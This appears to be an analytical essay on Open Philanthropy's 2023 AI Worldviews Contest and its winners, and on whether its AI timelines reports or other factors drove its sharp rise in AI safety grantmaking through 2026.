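Under the rules that Open Philanthropy (2023) published, entrants could estimate either the probability of AGI by the start of 2043 or the probability that AGI, if it arrived by 2070, would lead to an existential catastrophe through loss of human control. An anonymous panel of staff would award six prizes worth $225,000 in total. Judges would base two thirds of their assessment on how much an essay changed their beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the underlying concepts.

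The judges also disclosed their initial probabilities of AGI by 2043, which ranged from about 10% to about 45%. The lowest is about what Davidson's prior gives for that date, and the highest is a little below the 50% that his takeoff model gives, though the comparison is rough because the contest defined AGI slightly differently. At least some judges were therefore no more confident of early AGI than someone who knew nothing about how AI works, but the numbers don't show whether Davidson's prior was the reason.

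The contest received 135 entries. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named these six:

| Prize | Winner | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly become capable and stop sharing human goals |
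| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI is very unlikely to become deceptive by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable past cases can supply a prior for an AI catastrophe |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Forecasts of AI risk should allow for uncertainty in their inputs |

Only the essay about markets was mainly about timing. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich soon, or to kill everyone, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates after inflation would be high. Those rates were not high when the essay appeared. This challenge was useful because it didn't rely on evidence about the brain or the history of AI research, or on anyone at Open Philanthropy. But interest rates can reflect only what investors believe, and investors may not have thought much about AGI.

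Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a 2022 forecasting tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the organisation's views on AI. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but it had since recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later work. The tournament's superforecasters predicted spending on training runs less accurately than Cotra did.

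Two thirds of the score was for changing the judges' minds, but the announcement didn't say whether any judge's probability had changed. When a reader asked, Schukraft replied that the entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton", and that other staff might have picked different winners. He said it was no surprise that the winning essays were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were, because the judges had wanted the best challenges to their views.

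A harsher comment on Yudkowsky's post says that the contest predictably gave all its money to people who argued for longer timelines and lower risk, when events were moving the other way. This oversimplifies the judging, because *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), a forum page that collects contest posts, includes an essay arguing that transformative AGI by 2043 was less than 1% likely, and it didn't win. But the criticism is partly fair, because the judges' probabilities of AGI by 2043 ran from 10% to 45%. A good argument for 80% would have challenged them at least as much as one for 1%, and none of the winning essays argued for 80%.

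## Did the reports move Open Philanthropy's money?

The contest did little to change its judges' minds, but Open Philanthropy meant its research on AI timelines to guide how it divided its money. Its grants for AI safety have grown enormously since the reports came out. Most of that growth came four or five years later, in 2025 and 2026, and the organisation's leaders attribute it mainly to what AI systems can now do.

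### How much money went to AI?

In 2024 the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping new organisations to start). It more than doubled that in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

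| Year | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | over $150 million by about September |

These totals start in 2024, and the evidence for earlier years is patchier. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. It gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. According to *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of its grants database, its AI funding rose by about $9 million a year up to mid-2022. A linear trend explained only 40% of the variation, as expected when a single grant can dominate a year's total.

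Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that grantmaking on all catastrophic risks, including AI and pandemics, increased more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 and then grew little in 2023. The sevenfold figure may refer to the number of grants. If it refers to dollars, the Georgetown grant alone implies a 2022 total of at least $385 million, about half of what the organisation gave to all causes in 2023.

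The totals also depend on how staff classify grants. Open Philanthropy listed a grant of about $1 million to ARENA, which trains engineers for technical AI alignment work, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" rather than AI. The database also generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures. According to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), these donors supplied about 15% of the funds the organisation raised or directed in 2024. Estimates of its AI safety spending in 2024 therefore differ widely. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical research alone at $46 million, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts $63.6 million. Both are far below the $168 million in the table, which covers more kinds of work.

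AI has received more money and a larger share of the total. The organisation directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, more than 50% above the year before, and AI's share rose from roughly a quarter to roughly a third. But funding for other causes has also grown. In July 2026 the organisation announced $1 billion for the charities that GiveWell recommends, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. If AI grants total close to $1 billion in 2026, they will make up less than half of that year's total.

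The clearest shift away from global health came in 2023, when Open Philanthropy decided to reduce its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year, its 2020 level. It also aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. Berger also gave other reasons for the reduction, including that GiveWell had succeeded in attracting other large donors.

### Three explanations for the increase

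Each of the main explanations predicts something different about when the money moved and what else moved with it:

- **The reports caused the increase.** Spending on AI should have sped up soon after 2020 and 2021, and by more than spending on other risks. Staff should mention the reports' findings when they explain their budgets.
- **The reports confirmed a decision from 2016.** Open Philanthropy should have made large AI grants before the reports existed, and their publication should have changed little.
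- **Spending followed other things.** It should have risen and fallen with progress in AI, the donors' wealth, and the number of people able to make grants or use them. Other causes should often have moved at the same time.

The grants to OpenAI and Georgetown show that Open Philanthropy was prepared to spend tens of millions of dollars on AI before any of the five reports came out. Its decision to prioritize AI therefore can't have depended on the reports, though its later budgets might have.

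The case that the reports moved money is strongest for 2020 to 2022, when catastrophic-risk grantmaking was growing quickly and Karnofsky, who relied on the reports for his forecasts, was running the organisation. But money also seemed plentiful then. The donors' assets had not yet fallen, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was starting to give large sums to the same causes through the FTX Future Fund. Open Philanthropy helped buy Wytham Abbey, a venue near Oxford for events about catastrophic risks. Berger later explained that FTX's huge commitments had made resources look more abundant and lowered the organisation's standard for grants.

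The next two years are harder to reconcile with the idea that forecasts drove spending. In 2022 the donors' assets fell by about half, largely because the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, dropped. Open Philanthropy paused new commitments on catastrophic risks until early 2023. Yet in 2022 Cotra also moved her median date for transformative AI a decade earlier. If timelines had been the main influence on the budget, it should have gone up.

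Biosecurity provides another test, because none of the five reports is about pandemics. From 2024 to 2025, biosecurity grants grew about 2.2-fold and AI grants about 2.1-fold. The similar growth suggests a common cause, such as more money or quicker decisions. The comparison is imperfect because AI could help people design dangerous pathogens, so a belief in rapid AI progress is also a reason to spend more on biosecurity.

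### What staff gave as their reasons

Berger's account is especially useful because he began as a sceptic. He became co-chief executive in 2021, the year Davidson's two reports came out, and was mainly responsible for global health and related causes. In his letter of March 2026, published by Coefficient Giving, he recalled doubting at first that the AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. In each of the past few years he had expected on some level that progress would slow down, but it hadn't. As evidence he pointed to METR's measurements, Epoch AI's index and AI systems that were doing significant engineering work. He still had his doubts after the reports came out, and only later evidence changed his mind.

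Recent events also influenced Open Philanthropy's review of its priorities, which began at the end of 2022. Berger listed the fall in the donors' assets, the collapse of FTX and the surge of interest in AI. He also said that rapid advances in AI had made him expect more transformative results. Some of his colleagues were less surprised, because they had already thought such breakthroughs likely. They may have got that view from the reports or held it since 2016.

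Later explanations follow the same pattern. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* cites the 2016 estimate and later developments, such as models that can operate a computer and spending of more than $200 billion on AI data centres in 2024. Its main text names none of the five reports. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, an invitation to apply for grants, also cites steady progress and the many AI researchers who expect human-level AI within a decade. The head of the AI and biosecurity teams gave similar reasons for the growth of 2026: better models, AI agents that write code, soaring revenue at AI companies and personal experience of using the systems.

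Such statements are limited evidence. By 2025, a reader who doubted that AI mattered would have found a new model more persuasive than a 2020 report, so staff had good reason to mention the model even if the report had influenced them more. Grant write-ups could show a more direct influence, but they can be very brief. The ARENA entry gives the programme's purpose, the amount and the focus area but no forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, and such an entry would look the same whether or not a forecast had affected the decision.

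The reports had one direct link to the grants through Cotra, who managed Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants until 2024. If her forecast had been enough to increase spending, it should have done so here. But the programme committed only about $50 million in 2024, a rate of spending that Berger later called too slow.

Berger also wrote in 2026 that there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI for safety work and a funding plan. The same must be true of a report on timelines, which doesn't cover whom to fund. Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith all left the organisation in 2025, and Berger described rebuilding a research team that could better inform grants as a "potential priority" for 2026.

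The evidence best fits the explanation that Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016 and that its AI budget later followed its available money, its staff and progress in AI. The reports may still have helped sustain that priority between 2020 and 2022, when the organisation had much less evidence from AI systems themselves than it did later.

### How low would the forecast have to be?

A simple model shows how much could have depended on the forecast. Suppose the value of working on a risk is

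*value = probability × stakes × tractability*

and compare AI with an engineered pandemic. Davidson's 8% is the only number below that comes from a report. The others are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | AI | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2036 | 8% | 2% (assumed) |
| Average stakes if it happens | 1 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) |
| Tractability | 0.5 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) |
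| Value | 4 | 2 |

AGI's arrival wouldn't in itself be a disaster, so the stakes of 1 represent a 10% chance that it leads to a catastrophe ten times as bad as the pandemic. Tractability is lower because no one knows much about what AGI will look like.

On these numbers, AI is worth twice as much as pandemics. The two are equal if the probability of AGI falls to 4%, which is Davidson's forecast when he counts only calendar years. At his low estimate of 1%, AI is worth a quarter as much as pandemics.

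Losing the comparison would not mean losing all the money. Berger wrote that where good data are lacking, the organisation tends to treat returns as logarithmic, so that doubling the money in a field halves the value of the next dollar. If these were the only two causes and nobody else funded them, the best plan would be to divide the budget in proportion to their values:

| Probability of AGI by 2036 | AI's value compared with pandemics | AI's share of the budget |
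|---|---|---|
| 18% (Davidson's high estimate) | 4.5 times | 82% |
| 10% (Karnofsky's minimum in 2016) | 2.5 times | 71% |
| 8% (Davidson's central estimate) | 2 times | 67% |
| 4% (calendar years only) | equal | 50% |
| 1% (Davidson's low estimate) | a quarter | 20% |

Even if staff had followed this model exactly, replacing Karnofsky's 10% with Davidson's 8% would have reduced AI's share only from 71% to 67%. A forecast of 1% would have reduced it much more.

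The collapse of FTX mattered more than the gap between 10% and 8%. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. Without that money, expected funding for these risks fell by more than half, so by the same logarithmic rule the value of an extra dollar more than doubled. A timelines report would have had to raise the estimate from 8% to more than 16% to increase the value of an extra dollar spent on AI by as much.

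The 4% break-even point depends on the assumed stakes and tractability. If an AI catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the pandemic instead of ten times, the break-even point falls to 0.4%, and AI ranks ahead across Davidson's whole range of 1% to 18%. If tractability is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the break-even point rises to 20%, and AI ranks behind across that range. A forecast can therefore decide the ranking only if the stakes and tractability put the break-even point within the range of plausible results.

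Tractability may be the hardest of the three to estimate, because one success can be worth far more than the cost of the work would suggest. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives the example of a report on the nuclear weapons of the disintegrating Soviet Union. Its authors presented it to two American senators at a meeting arranged by the president of the Carnegie foundation. Later that year, the senators introduced a law that provided hundreds of millions of dollars to help former Soviet states dismantle their stockpiles.

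Open Philanthropy favoured AI more strongly than this model does with an 8% probability of AGI. About 85% of the money it committed to AI and biosecurity in 2024 and 2025 went to AI, a share the model gives only if the probability is about 22%. Staff may have expected AGI sooner than Davidson's prior implies, thought the stakes were higher, or found more good grants in AI.

### Would staff have acted on a low forecast?

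The model leaves out anything after 2036, which partly explains why Karnofsky would have ranked AI lower, but not dropped it, if the 20-year probability had been negligible. Even so, a very low forecast in 2016 could have left Open Philanthropy with a smaller team and fewer contacts in the field later.

By the time Davidson published his prior, a moderately low forecast would probably have changed few grants. Berger explained why by comparing the organisation's two main portfolios. Most opportunities in global health are about equally cost-effective, so a small change in the standard for grants affects whether many of them qualify. Opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks vary much more, and some are far above the standard. If the probability of AGI fell from 10% to 8%, each AI grant would lose a fifth of its estimated value, and only grants that had barely qualified would be rejected.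 A fall from 8% to 1% would rule out every grant that had not been at least eight times as cost-effective as the standard requires.

Berger attributed Open Philanthropy's low spending on technical AI safety up to 2024 to disappointment with the results of earlier grants and difficulty hiring qualified senior staff. Doubts about tractability therefore did limit the AI budget, but the timelines reports did not try to measure tractability. No published statement shows that staff raised or cut the budget because of Davidson's 8% estimate or because economists doubted his growth report.

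### Was the shift too slow or too large?

In his review of 2023, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Berger, wrote that it had hired too slowly for its work on catastrophic risks. Its programme staff had only doubled between 2019 and 2022, so there were too few people to take up the opportunities that appeared when public interest in AI surged. A year later he said the organisation was "playing catchup" on technical AI safety because it had been slow to recognise that better models made the research more useful. He also thought it had probably been too slow to hire dedicated staff for information security, such as preventing the theft of AI models.

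Outside critics agreed that good projects lacked money. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a forum post for donors, argued that giving right away could be especially valuable because new donors would probably fill the worst gaps within a couple of years. Open Philanthropy's pace mattered a great deal to the field, since it supplied $63.6 million of the $111.2 million in the tally of 2024 grants.

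This criticism is largely right for 2023 and 2024. Karnofsky had published a probability of more than 10% by 2036, and Cotra's own figure was 35%. Yet Open Philanthropy devoted only about 7% of its giving in 2024 to technical AI safety. Researchers were scarce and had less to study because models were weaker then, but a funder that believed those forecasts had reason to hire grantmakers earlier.

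Total spending can also understate what an early start achieved. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the programme that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. According to Berger's 2026 letter, the programme reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security.

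Other critics think the organisation committed too much. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) describes a squeeze on global health funding to support AI and similar priorities, though its author later added data that changed some of the conclusions. This complaint was stronger in 2023, when Open Philanthropy scaled back its support for GiveWell's charities while looking for ways to spend more on catastrophic risks. It is much weaker for 2026 because of the $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations.

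The Wytham Abbey grant was easy for these critics to attack. Berger said he should have objected to the grant, which had become a symbol of hypocrisy and self-interest in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell the building. The disappointing early results in technical AI safety are a more serious point in the critics' favour, because they suggest that spending much more before 2022 might have achieved little.

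Some people also doubt that transformative AI is close. When George Rosenfeld, deputy director of the catastrophic-risk team, published *A personal letter on transformative AI*, one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

The organisation is now planning for the possibility that such doubters are wrong. In 2025, Claire Zabel launched a team to work out what it should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams divide their work by subject and allow for a range of dates. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and it has sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Staff approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after their first conversation about it. They also approved $160 million, their largest AI safety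 grant so far, for a new organisation, Resolution.

The speed of the change surprised the organisation's leaders. In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase much that year, because staff might focus on starting organisations that could use more money later. Within six months, the organisation was on course to nearly triple its AI giving.

Unlike the caution of 2024, spending at this rate risks using money poorly if transformative AI is decades away. The head of the AI and biosecurity teams wrote that most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI were a long way off. That is easy to accept for training researchers or studying how models behave, but harder to accept for a budget of $1 billion a year, because a funder with decades to spare could wait, learn which projects worked and spend the money better. The argument for spending now is that organisations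 need time to hire and grow, so money given today is worth more than the same amount in two years. This argument is much stronger if AI will transform the world by 2030 than if it will take until 2060.
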